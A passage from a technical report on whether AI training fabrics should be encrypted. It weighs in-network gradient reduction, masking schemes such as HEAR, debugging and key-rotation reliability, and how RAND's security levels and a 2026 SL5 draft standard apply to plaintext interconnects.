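An operator could instead use end-to-end encryption and give the switches the keys. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) points out that when a network chooses routes dynamically, nobody knows in advance which switches will add the gradients, so every switch would need the keys. The switches would also have to take part in every key change, which Hoefler and colleagues describe as costly and a source of new vulnerabilities. They suggest using separate keys for the data that switches add, so that the switches could read the gradients but not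 the rest of the traffic.

Network cards can also do the addition instead of the switches. End-to-end encryption normally ends at the card, so only the card has to read the plaintext. This reduces reads and writes to the accelerator's memory, but unlike in-network reduction, it doesn't halve network traffic.

### Masks that cancel

Each server can also disguise its gradient by adding a secret number, called a mask. The servers choose masks that cancel out in the total. This example uses arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits.

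| Server | Gradient | Mask | What the switch sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 7 | 71 | 78 |
| C | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The masks add up to 200, which is 0 modulo 100, so the switches get the right answer without seeing any of the original values. If A's mask is random, the 45 reveals nothing about A's gradient, because every value from 0 to 99 is equally compatible with it. The servers need new masks for every gradient at every step, since reused masks would reveal how the values had changed.

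This simple version still reveals the total to the root switch. The total is the most useful number to an attacker who wants to reconstruct the model, because the optimizer uses it to update the weights. The servers can hide it by leaving one mask in the sum. If A uses 60 instead of 40, the switches receive 65, 78 and 98 and compute 41. Every server then subtracts the extra 20, a value the switches don't have.

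HEAR ("homomorphically encrypted all-reduce") uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Each server generates pseudorandom numbers from secret keys, adds its own number to each value and subtracts its neighbor's. All but one of these numbers cancel in the total, and the servers remove the one that remains. For each value, a server generates at most two numbers to mask it and one to unmask the sum, however many servers take part. For integers, the masked data is no larger than the original, and existing switches can add it without modification.

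Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on a supercomputer with a 100 Gb/s network, using 16-mebibyte messages of integers. The unprotected all-reduce reached 11.1 gigabytes per second per server, and the masked version reached 9.5, about 85% of that speed. As they added servers, HEAR stayed at about 80% of the unprotected speed. They ran it on top of the machine's standard communication library, so the test measures how much masking slows the all-reduce, not how fast masked data moves through SHARP switches.

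In simulated training with 32-bit floating-point gradients, HEAR made each step 31% longer for ResNet-152, whose communication consists entirely of all-reduces. For three other models, including GPT-3, it added 3% to 17.5%.

The server's processor generated the masks in these tests, which would be hard to do at the speed of a modern fabric. One core could mask 9 gigabytes per second and unmask 18. A port running at 800 Gb/s carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, so masking the outgoing data and unmasking the incoming data would take about 17 cores, even if the work divided perfectly among them. A server with eight ports would need more than 130. Training software would probably have to generate the masks on the GPUs, or chipmakers would have to build mask generation into network cards.

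### The trouble with floating-point gradients

Gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Adding a large random mask to a small floating-point number would erase most of its digits, so HEAR multiplies instead. All the servers multiply their values for a given parameter by the same secret factor, then divide the sum by that factor. With gradients of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a factor of 3, the switches receive 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 and add them to get 6.3. Dividing by 3 gives the correct sum, 2.1.

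This gives weaker protection than the integer version. Someone who taps the cables of both A and B can divide 1.5 by 2.1 and learn the ratio of their gradients without knowing the factor. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme encrypts equal values on different servers identically. They claim security only against an attacker who sees encrypted data, whereas the integer version also withstands one who can choose some of the data the servers encrypt.

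The floating-point version also needs different switches. HEAR makes the exponent two bits longer and lets it wrap around like the numbers in the modulo example, which standard floating-point hardware doesn't do. The two extra bits either reduce the number's precision or make the message longer. HEAR also has no direct way to represent infinity or "not a number", values that training software commonly uses to detect a failed step.

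Operators could avoid these problems by converting gradients to integers. NVIDIA lists sums of 16-, 32- and 64-bit integers among the operations that SHARP supports. But with 512 servers, the sum can be 512 times as large as a single gradient, so 16-bit integers would have to keep 9 bits free, leaving 7 for each gradient. Using 32-bit integers would leave enough room, but it would double the traffic compared with two-byte gradients and cancel the saving from in-network reduction.

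Masks don't protect integrity either. A compromised switch could add 10 to the total, and the servers would unmask the wrong answer without noticing. Some authentication tags remain valid after addition, but Chrapek and colleagues estimate that the tags could add more than 200% to the size of the data, and they know of none that work for floating-point numbers.

Since HEAR, *NET-SA* (2025) has proposed combining secure aggregation, a family of methods for adding up private values, with in-network computing. *DPAR* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its all-reduce on differential privacy, which generally uses noise to limit what an observer can infer about individual inputs. That is a weaker guarantee than keeping the data secret. In January 2026, Hoefler and colleagues still described homomorphic encryption as limited and most effective for integers. Operators therefore can't yet count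 on masks to protect a large training run.

### What giving up the feature would cost

The remaining option is to encrypt end to end and have the servers add the gradients. In one example from Hoefler and colleagues, accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for an all-reduce, and in-network reduction shortens the step by 11%. A 10-second step would take about 8.9 seconds, so an operator who gave up in-network reduction would make each step about 12% longer. This is far more than the slowdown from encryption itself, which should be well under 1% with fast network cards.

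The loss would be smaller in many jobs. The example assumes that accelerators spend all their waiting time on an operation that switches can speed up, and that the operator already uses in-network reduction at full efficiency. Hoefler and colleagues give several reasons why many operators may not:

- Each switch can support only a limited number of trees, and the operator has to build and remove them as jobs start and stop. Several customers on one fabric make this harder.
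- Sums need more bits than the numbers that go into them. If servers send 8-bit gradients, the switches may have to pass 16-bit or larger sums to one another, which uses up the saving.
- New number formats for AI appear faster than new generations of switches, so a switch may be unable to add the format that a training job uses.

The paper, co-written by engineers from Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, predicts that adoption will remain gradual over the next few years. It is more optimistic about systems in which a single switch does all the adding, because these would be simpler to engineer.

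Amazon's encrypted fabric shows that a large operator can do without the feature, since the traffic is already encrypted when it reaches the switches.

### Which training traffic the reason covers

Even on a fabric that uses in-network reduction, switches need to read only the data they add. That includes the gradients in an all-reduce or a reduce-scatter, but not the weights in an all-gather.

Switches can speed up an all-gather by copying data. Each server sends its shard once and the switches copy it to all the others, so the shard doesn't have to pass through the ring from one server to the next. A switch can copy ciphertext as easily as plaintext, provided that all the receivers have the key and the authentication tag doesn't cover any header fields that the switch changes. In-network reduction is therefore a reason to leave gradients readable, but not the weights, which a thief would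 most want.

Encrypting everything would still slow a sharded training job somewhat. In a reduce-scatter done by the switches, each server sends almost all of its gradients but receives only the summed slice that it stores. In an all-gather where the switches copy the data, each server sends a little and receives a lot. When the two run at the same time, the first mostly uses each port's outgoing bandwidth and the second its incoming bandwidth, so together they can take about half as long as they would in a ring. If the switches could copy but not add, each server would have to receive a full load of both gradients and weights, and most of this advantage would disappear. To keep it, an operator could encrypt only the weights end to end, if the hardware could encrypt some connections and not others.

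Support for all-gather and reduce-scatter is fairly recent. *NCCL Release 2.27.3*, the notes for a version of NVIDIA's communication library, lists combined NVLink and InfiniBand SHARP support for both operations as a new feature. *NCCL Release 2.31.2* describes a different method for the same operations, which uses the NVLink switches inside each server and a tree algorithm between servers. This method is off by default.

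Other training traffic gains nothing from addition in the switches. Mixture-of-experts models send data to the right experts through an all-to-all exchange, in which every accelerator sends different data to every other one, so the switches have nothing to add up or copy. Pipeline parallelism sends activations from one accelerator to the next, which also leaves the switches nothing to combine. In-network reduction therefore can't explain why an operator leaves this traffic unencrypted.

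### Which clusters the reason covers

Operators rarely disclose whether they use in-network reduction for large training runs. Even if an InfiniBand fabric supports SHARP, training jobs may not use it. The published features of MRC, the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use on their largest clusters, don't include adding up gradients in the switches. MRC also spreads packets over many paths, which makes in-network reduction harder because corresponding packets from different servers must reach the same switch.

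For InfiniBand clusters, the conflict between SHARP and encryption is mostly hypothetical, because InfiniBand has no encryption for RDMA traffic. An operator who turned SHARP off would still have a plaintext fabric. Ethernet operators can encrypt, but many have no in-network reduction to lose. One exception is Slingshot, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Ethernet-based network for supercomputers. Its switches contain hardware for floating-point reductions, according to a company presentation that described its results as preliminary (Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2025).

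The conflict is more immediate on scale-up links, where NVIDIA offers both encryption and addition in the switches. NVIDIA says NVLink SHARP provides hardware multicast, and the company's communication library relies on it when using the switches to add up data. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks multicast on Blackwell GPUs, so software that depends on multicast has to use another method.

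But encryption may not be the only obstacle. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the multicast functions as unsupported in the confidential mode for eight Hopper GPUs too, even though that mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. The switches could read that data, so NVIDIA must have had another reason to disable the feature. It is unclear whether Rubin's rack-scale confidential mode restores it.

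More operators may face this choice as standards develop. UALink makes both in-network collectives and encryption optional. According to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a UALink switch may support no collectives, only simple operations such as copying and adding, or larger operations built from them. The Ultra Ethernet group also plans to add in-network reduction, according to Hoefler and colleagues, several of whom work on the standard. Ultra Ethernet's existing encryption, TSS, runs end to end, so a buyer who wants both features will need in-network reduction that either gives the switches keys or works on masked data.

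## Debugging and reliability

Operators also leave fabrics unencrypted because plaintext is easier to operate. Encryption hides parts of each packet that engineers may want to read when diagnosing a fault. It also requires keys, which can stop a training run if they expire or don't match.

Operators rarely put this reason in writing. The closest thing to a formal statement is in a Google engineer's 2024 Netdev talk on PSP, which lists per-flow monitoring inside the network among the protocol's goals. But Google treated this monitoring as a requirement for its encryption, not as a reason to leave traffic unencrypted.

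Araujo and colleagues write that very small teams have to manage networks with many thousands of switches. They turned off dynamic routing, which normally lets switches find new routes around failures, because it interfered with MRC's own method of avoiding broken paths. A team that removes a standard feature to make its network more predictable has some reason to be wary of adding encryption keys to every connection.

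### What engineers look at when a run stalls

A collective operation can stall because of a bad cable, a faulty network card, an overloaded switch or a GPU that never joined. Operators need to find the cause quickly because these faults often don't clear up by themselves. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes what Meta's staff check on the network. When a job fails, the three most important network counters are those for packets that arrive out of sequence, links that drop and come back, and acknowledgements that don't arrive in time. Staff also watch the switches for full buffers, dropped packets and pauses longer than 200 milliseconds, and regularly send test messages between servers.

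Packet-loss counters still work when traffic is encrypted. A network card can count out-of-sequence packets after decrypting them, and a switch can count the packets it drops without reading them. The out-of-sequence counter showed Meta's engineers some losses that they could not find recorded anywhere else.

Encryption makes it harder to find faults by copying packets at a switch and reading their headers. Suppose server A sends server B packets 501 to 504 on one connection, and 503 never arrives. If 503 appears in the copy from the first switch but not in the copy from the second, it was lost between the two copying points. The table shows what engineers could still read at a switch if the traffic were encrypted.

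| Information | Link encryption (MACsec) | IPsec | Encryption that leaves the transport header readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch counters for drops, buffers and pauses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IP addresses and congestion marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RoCE connection and sequence numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Memory address and memory key | Yes | No | Depends on the setting |
| Gradients and weights | Yes | No | No |

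MACsec hides packet contents only from a device attached to the cable itself. *P4-MACsec* (2019) explains that MACsec copies the Ethernet addresses from the original packet, so that device can still see them.

IPsec hides the RoCE header but adds its own sequence number, which stays readable. In the example, engineers could still see that a packet had disappeared between the two switches. But if one IPsec key covered several connections, they couldn't tell which connection the packet belonged to.

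PSP lets the operator choose where encryption starts in the packet, much as TSS can leave some headers readable. The authentication tag can still cover the readable part.

Packet trimming is harder to combine with encryption. When a switch is congested, MRC can have it cut off a packet's data and forward only the headers, so the receiver can immediately request the packet again. An IPsec packet carries its authentication tag at the end, so trimming would remove the tag and the receiver would discard the rest. The sender would then take longer to detect the loss. Ultra Ethernet also uses trimming, which the security part of its specification addresses.

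### Spreading traffic over many paths

At Meta, the switches read part of the RoCE header. A switch usually has several equally good paths to a destination and picks one using a hash, a short number computed from the packet's IP addresses, UDP ports and protocol. Packets with the same values follow the same path, which keeps them in order.

This works well for ordinary data-center traffic, which consists of many small flows, but training produces a few very large ones. In Meta's 128-GPU jobs, each GPU used only four connections on average for an all-reduce, so several large flows could land on one link while other links sat nearly idle.

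Meta's engineers tried splitting each transfer over more connections. This helped less than they expected, because some connections had the same UDP source port and the switches couldn't tell them apart. They then configured the switches to include the RoCE connection number in the hash. Together, the changes improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%. Juniper's *Queue-Pair Hashing for RDMA Flows* describes the same feature for Juniper switches, so other operators may rely on it too.

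Suppose two cards share 16 connections, the network has 16 paths between them, and all the connections use the same ports. If the switches leave the connection number out of their hash, every packet takes the same path. Including it spreads the connections over about 10 paths (16 × (1 − (15/16)^16)). If the operator then turns on IPsec with a single tunnel between the cards, the switches can no longer read the connection numbers, and all the traffic returns to one path. The resulting congestion could slow training far more than the encryption itself.

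The sending card can prevent this by putting a short digest of the hidden fields in a UDP source port outside the encrypted part. The switches already include that port in their hash, so they need no changes. Acharya and Holbrook proposed this for IPsec in *UDP encapsulated ESP for ECMP* (2023), and PSP also uses the outer source port to spread traffic. The IETF's *EESP* (2026), a draft successor to IPsec's packet format, provides a separate field to identify the flow. An operator still needs cards that support one of these methods.

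Newer transports rely less on what switches can read. MRC's sender chooses a path for each packet and encodes it in the UDP source port and a field of the IPv6 header, or writes the list of switches into an outer address. In MetaRoCE, Meta's own successor to RoCE, the network card also picks paths through the source port, and the switches need to provide only congestion marking and ordinary hashing (Meta, 2026). An encrypted version of either protocol would have to leave these fields, or copies of them, unencrypted, but the switches would no longer need the connection number. The objection therefore applies mainly to older RoCE fabrics like the one Meta described in 2024.

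### Finding faults from the servers

Engineers can also collect most of the evidence at the endpoints, where the data is already plaintext. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses for this. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it gathers records from the communication library on every GPU. When a job hangs, the tool identifies which collective operations are holding up the others, and then which GPUs are holding up those operations.

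The researchers tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs each. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list in the rest. An analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs with 32,000 GPUs or more. Fabric encryption wouldn't affect the tool, because it never reads packets from the network.

A tool that traces a fault to a server may not identify the cable responsible. To find the cable, OpenAI and Microsoft use a system called Clustermapper, which sends a test packet over every link in the network each millisecond. Each packet travels to a switch and back to the server that sent it. If packets to the nearest switch return but those to the next switch don't, the fault is beyond the first switch. Test packets contain no weights, so an operator could leave them unencrypted.

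Endpoint tools also miss some problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes failed network cards that made training jobs hang without an error message, because a bug in NVIDIA's communication library kept the errors from reaching the training software. If two cards implement the protocol differently, engineers may need to see exactly what each one sent.

To let engineers read all the traffic while debugging, an operator can temporarily switch to authentication without encryption, if the hardware supports it. While encryption is off, the operator should run a test job whose weights have no value. This method fails if the fault appears only when encryption is on. Engineers would then have to give their analysis software the encryption keys, which makes that software a target for attackers.

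Meta's published troubleshooting examples suggest that engineers rarely need to read packet contents, although there are only two examples. In one, engineers traced increased latency to a new version of the switch software by comparing it with the version on a faster cluster. In the other, switches reported dropped packets, and engineers traced the losses to a wrong assumption about buffer size. Neither account mentions reading packet contents.

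### How one failure stops a run

Encryption could also cause failures itself. Most large training jobs are synchronous, which means all the accelerators must finish a step before any of them starts the next. If server B can't receive server A's gradients, B can't complete its sum, the servers waiting for B can't complete theirs, and soon the whole job is idle. Operators usually recover by restarting every server from the last checkpoint.

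These interruptions are already frequent. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during its Llama 3 run, including 35 network faults, according to figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is about one every three hours, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, since the job ran on about 2,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate, 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, for a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. Switches and cables caused 36 of that job's 678 interruptions, while GPU memory faults caused 155.

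Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their solution restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

Networks have also become better at handling broken links. During an OpenAI job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a switch repeatedly cut four links. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, because MRC moved the traffic to other paths.

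A failed end-to-end key can be worse than a failed link. If two hosts have different keys, the receiver rejects the sender's packets whichever path they take, so MRC's extra paths don't help. With MACsec, a failed key disables only one cable, and MRC can treat it like any other broken link.

### What a failed key change would cost

Operators have to change keys because AES-GCM becomes insecure if a sender uses the same counter value twice with one key. An 800 Gb/s port can send about 24 million full-sized packets per second, so a 32-bit counter would run out in about three minutes. MACsec and IPsec both offer 64-bit counters, which would last for thousands of years at that rate, so operators who use them schedule key changes according to their security policy.

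A key change can fail if the sender starts using the new key before the receiver has it, or if the service that issues keys is down. There appears to be no published case of a failed key change stopping a training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the closest case, a job that crashed when its workload identity credentials expired. These credentials prove a program's identity to other services and don't encrypt traffic, but traffic keys can expire in the same way.

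Suppose a failed key change stops a job on 10,000 accelerators that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. On average, the job loses 15 minutes of work. If staff or software take 5 minutes to notice the failure and the restart takes 10, the total is half an hour:

10,000 accelerators × 0.5 hours = 5,000 accelerator-hours

At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the failure costs $15,000. But at Meta's newer interruption rate, a cluster of this size (1,250 servers) would already have about 86 interruptions in a 30-day month. One failed key change a month would increase the number of interruptions by about 1% and waste less than 0.1% of the month's accelerator-hours.

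The software that manages encryption keys would have to be very reliable to avoid stopping training jobs often. If a job uses 10,000 network cards, each card changes its keys once a day, and one change in a million fails, the job stops about once every 100 days. With one failure in 10,000 changes, it stops about once a day.

A fault that affects every server at once would waste much more computing time. If an expired certificate kept all the servers from getting new keys, restarting the job wouldn't help until staff had found and fixed the problem. A six-hour outage would waste 60,000 accelerator-hours.

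### Changing keys in stages

Operators can avoid many of these failures by letting the old and new keys overlap:

1. Each receiver installs the new key and continues to accept the old one.
2. The operator's software confirms that every receiver has the new key.
3. The senders switch to the new key.
4. The receivers delete the old key once the last packets using it have arrived.

If a server fails the check in step 2, the operator can postpone the key change while training continues on the old key. Existing protocols let old and new keys overlap. A MACsec channel can hold several keys at once, and a PSP card keeps two device keys, so connections based on the older one still work after a change. Those connections must get new keys before the next change, or they will fail.

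An operator can also try each change on a few servers first, or schedule it just after a checkpoint, when a restart would lose little work. Renewing certificates well before they expire reduces the risk of a cluster-wide failure.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a key change fails despite these precautions. MACsec equipment commonly offers a setting that lets traffic continue as plaintext if the key exchange fails. This keeps the job running, but it also lets an attacker who can disrupt the key exchange turn off the encryption. An operator who chooses this setting needs an alarm whenever a link falls back to plaintext.

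## What the security levels for model weights ask of the fabric

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, proposed five security levels for model weights, which Google DeepMind and the SL5 Task Force have since used to set targets. Whether a plaintext training fabric meets the second level depends on how one reads a single sentence. The higher levels add requirements that are hard to meet with a plaintext fabric, and a 2026 draft standard for the highest level explicitly requires encryption between accelerators.

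### Five levels for five classes of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number.

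| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
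| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

For each level, RAND lists a benchmark set of security measures that it estimates to be the minimum. To build these lists, RAND estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed at each of 38 kinds of attack. A measure against a particular attack generally appears at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of success. One of the 38 is wiretapping, which RAND describes as including tapping Ethernet cables and capturing weights in transit.

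The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. But RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that falls short of what the experts thought necessary hasn't formally failed a level.

RAND's security levels also cover only theft, not sabotage, so they are a poor guide to whether a fabric needs authentication tags to protect gradients from tampering.

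### What the benchmarks require when weights move

At SL1, a company should encrypt weights when it sends them over an untrusted network such as the internet. A private fabric inside the company's own data hall doesn't count as untrusted, so it can carry weights in plaintext.

The SL2 rule is broader: "Plaintext weights are not transported over public or unencrypted channels." Under a separate item, the company should encrypt network communications by default. RAND's examples for that item are protocols for web traffic, remote logins, office Wi-Fi, file sharing and staff directories. Accelerators in a training job use none of these protocols to exchange weights or gradients.

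SL3 adds nothing specific about encrypting weights in transit, but it strengthens physical protection. Every route from a public space to the machines should pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff should search the premises often for intruders (for example, every hour) and regularly for unauthorized devices (for example, every month). The company also needs two independent layers of security.

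At SL4, weights should stay in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from the outside world. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. SL4 also calls for confidential computing "when available" and for four independent layers of security.

SL5 calls for eight layers and for storing weights either on a completely isolated network or inside specialized tamper-proof devices. RAND expected training to take place on the isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes could leave each month. Staff would inspect every device on that network frequently, perhaps weekly, for signs of tampering such as drill holes and replaced cables. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

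The benchmarks contain only two direct rules about encrypting weights in transit, one at SL1 and one at SL2. They don't mention InfiniBand, NVLink or training fabrics, so the SL2 rule can be read in two ways.

### The strict reading

On a strict reading, a plaintext fabric that carries weights doesn't meet SL2. Because the levels are cumulative, it doesn't meet any higher level either.

The wording supports this, because the SL2 rule, unlike the SL1 rule, is not limited to untrusted networks. RAND would not have needed the words "or unencrypted" if it had wanted SL2 to cover only public networks. Model training is also one of the five environments the benchmarks are meant to protect. A sharded training job sends weights between servers in every all-gather, so on a plaintext fabric it would break the rule at every step.

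The strict reading doesn't rule out every plaintext fabric. If an operator keeps a complete copy of the model in each rack, the fabric may carry only gradients, and the SL2 rule mentions only weights. But the weights then travel over NVLink or another scale-up link, which is also a channel.

Under the strict reading, the SL2 rule would cover NVLink traffic among eight GPUs in a server, which NVIDIA's customers could not yet encrypt when the levels came out in 2024. Almost nobody could then have trained a large model on NVIDIA GPUs at SL2. Yet RAND describes SL2 as mostly security fundamentals and industry best practices, and the experts largely agreed on what it should include. They are unlikely to have meant a rule that nearly every large training run would break.

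A strict reader could apply the rule to network cables and exempt the links inside a server. That distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the benchmarks. Even with that exemption, the rule would exclude every native InfiniBand fabric that carries weights, unless the accelerators encrypted the data first.

The word "transported" is ambiguous too. It may refer to moving a copy of the model, such as sending a checkpoint to a second data center. RAND puts the rule under the heading "Security During Transport and Use", and an all-gather is arguably both, since it sends weights across the network for the accelerators to use. If an all-gather counts as use, the relevant measure is confidential computing, which the benchmarks don't include until SL4.

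### The lenient reading

On a lenient reading, a guarded data hall is one protected space, and the SL2 rule applies only when weights leave it. The best support for this reading comes from the SL4 definitions, where RAND says a protected setup can be a single device or a whole data center. If it is a whole data center, the limits apply to its communications with the outside world.

Large training runs need the broader definition. For a 100-billion-parameter model of 200 gigabytes, sharded across four servers, a limit of 5% per year would allow 10 gigabytes to leave the protected setup. If each server were its own setup, it would have to send 150 gigabytes of weights to the other servers in a single forward pass, and would use up its yearly allowance a fifteenth of the way through. So the SL4 benchmark can allow training at this scale only if weights can move in bulk within the data center.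 The limit counts encrypted and unencrypted bytes alike, so it doesn't determine whether the weights can move as plaintext.

The outside standards that RAND cites also give the lenient reading some support. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, in a revision that still allowed physical safeguards in place of encryption. The SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that required for the most sensitive classified information, which can travel unencrypted inside a suitably controlled room.

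The lenient reading also fits the attackers SL2 is meant to stop. SL2 already requires the data center to have guards and admit only authorized people. A single outsider with several weeks and $10,000 is unlikely to get past the guards and tap the right cable, and RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model.

This reading's main weakness is that it borrows a definition from SL4 without SL4's conditions. At SL4, all connections to the outside world must pass through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Phones and laptops are banned near the setup, and no one person or pair of people can reach it without further approval. The company's hardware also needs its own room, so a locked cage in a shared hall would not qualify. Few operators at SL2 would meet all these conditions.

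Even an operator that meets them still has to follow the SL2 rule, because SL4 includes all the earlier measures. The reference to NIST doesn't cancel the rule either, because RAND says a company still needs any measure from an earlier level that is stricter than NIST's, "or an equivalent alternative". An operator could argue that a well-guarded hall is such an alternative, but would have to show that it protects the weights equally well.

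### The Zero Trust stages

RAND also links SL1 through SL4 to the four stages of the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Zero trust means treating the internal network as if an attacker had already broken into it. One of its principles, which CISA takes from NIST, is that an organization should secure all communication, wherever it takes place on the network.

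CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Networks Pillar*, a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the criteria for encrypting traffic at the first three stages:

| Security level | CISA stage | Encryption of network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | The organization encrypts minimal traffic and manages keys by hand or as the need arises. |
| SL2 | Initial | It begins to encrypt all traffic to internal applications, and prefers encryption for external ones. |
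| SL3 | Advanced | It encrypts all applicable internal and external protocols, and manages the issuing and replacement of keys. |

SL4 corresponds to the final stage, Optimal. CISA says each stage requires more protection than the one before, so SL4 should be at least as demanding as SL3.

A company can meet the Initial stage with a plaintext fabric, because SL2 only requires it to have begun encrypting its internal traffic. A plaintext fabric is harder to justify at the Advanced stage, because a company at SL3 would have to argue that the fabric's protocol isn't "applicable". That argument would be difficult for RoCE, which can run inside IPsec, and easier for native InfiniBand, which has no encryption to turn on. The criterion could therefore exempt the fabrics that are hardest to protect.

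It's also uncertain whether these stages were meant for training fabrics. CISA designed the model for federal agencies, whose networks mostly connect people, applications and services. RAND lists CISA's model among the measures for networks and sensitive assets other than weights. A company could argue that the accelerators in a training job are parts of one application, so their exchanges are not traffic to an application. But it would be strange to require encryption for a company's internal web pages and not for its most valuable AI model.

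### Independent layers and confidential computing

The requirement for independent layers is a more serious problem for a plaintext fabric. RAND's definition is that each layer should remain secure even if all the others fail completely. Testers should attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

If an operator at SL3 counts the guarded hall as its first layer, it needs a second layer that still protects the weights from someone who has gotten past the guards and locks. Passwords and access controls on the servers wouldn't stop that person from tapping a cable. Searching for unauthorized devices would help, but a tap installed just after a monthly search could stay in place for about 30 days. At 10 seconds per step, a training job would complete about 259,000 steps in that time.

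Encryption is an obvious candidate for the second layer, because a tap would yield only ciphertext even if physical security failed. RAND doesn't say that every layer must cover every route to the weights, so a plaintext fabric doesn't necessarily violate the requirement. But if the second layer doesn't cover the fabric, physical security is the cables' only protection. This is hard to justify at SL3, and harder at SL4 and SL5, which call for four and eight layers.

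RAND's call for confidential computing at SL4 strengthens the case for encrypting the fabric. RAND asks companies to encrypt the weights with a key that exists only inside protected hardware, and to run only approved code that cannot output the weights. These conditions fit inference, in which the hardware decrypts the weights, runs the finished model and returns only its response. Sharded training cannot meet them literally, because each accelerator has to send weights to others. The closest equivalent would be to treat the whole cluster as one protected system and encrypt the weights whenever they leave an accelerator, including when they cross the fabric.

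The words "when available" give operators some discretion. In 2024, RAND considered confidential computing on GPUs too immature for everyday use and noted that existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA's newest version covers a whole rack of GPUs, but a large training job needs many racks. RAND also left open whether and how its proposed tamper-proof devices for SL5 should synchronize weights between GPUs during training.

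The experts disagreed much more about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important.

The lenient reading is therefore the more plausible one at SL2, even though the strict reading fits RAND's wording better. From SL3 upward, guarding the hall is not enough to justify sending weights across a plaintext fabric, and at SL4 the benchmark points clearly toward encryption.

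### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 leaves much less room for interpretation. It places every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, including training systems, in "weight enclaves", the most sensitive parts of a company's most secure network. Accelerators in these enclaves must encrypt all data they send over "chip-to-chip interconnects" and be able to detect changes to it. The requirements therefore address both theft and sabotage, and they apply to gradients as well as weights.

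These rules apply in addition to strict physical protection. The enclaves sit inside windowless, shielded rooms with double-door entrances, where at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Under the usual US rules, a protected cable route can replace encryption, but Thiergart and colleagues require both for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even when it only goes to a nearby building.

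The security levels are meant to keep model weights safe even if an attacker intercepts the traffic between accelerators, takes over a server's main software, or physically attacks the hardware. A guarded room addresses only some of these threats.

The draft gives NVLink, UALink and "custom fabrics" as examples of chip-to-chip interconnects. NVLink and UALink are scale-up links, and "custom fabrics" probably refers to proprietary networks such as Google's ICI. The list omits InfiniBand and Ethernet, and someone could argue that they are exempt because they connect network cards and switches, not accelerator chips.

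That argument is weak because the list only gives examples, and the rule is meant to prevent interception "during distributed operation", which describes most of what a training fabric does. Encrypting the two-meter links inside a rack but not the longer cables between racks would also make little sense.

A second rule in the draft covers the fabric more clearly. Data has to arrive at an accelerator already encrypted, and the accelerator has to encrypt it again before the server's other hardware or software can access it. In an ordinary server, gradients reach the fabric through a network card that the server controls. Under this rule, the accelerator would have to encrypt them before they reached the card, whether the card then sent them over InfiniBand, Ethernet or anything else.

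This is stricter than the end-to-end encryption operators can buy today, which starts only at the network card. An operator that used IPsec or PSP in its network cards would protect the cables and switches but still not meet the draft's requirements. Under the draft, switches could not add up ordinary gradients, because only accelerators may decrypt the data.

Accelerators must also authenticate one another cryptographically before they exchange data, without relying on the servers that house them. InfiniBand's partition keys would not meet this requirement because they do not establish a chip's identity.

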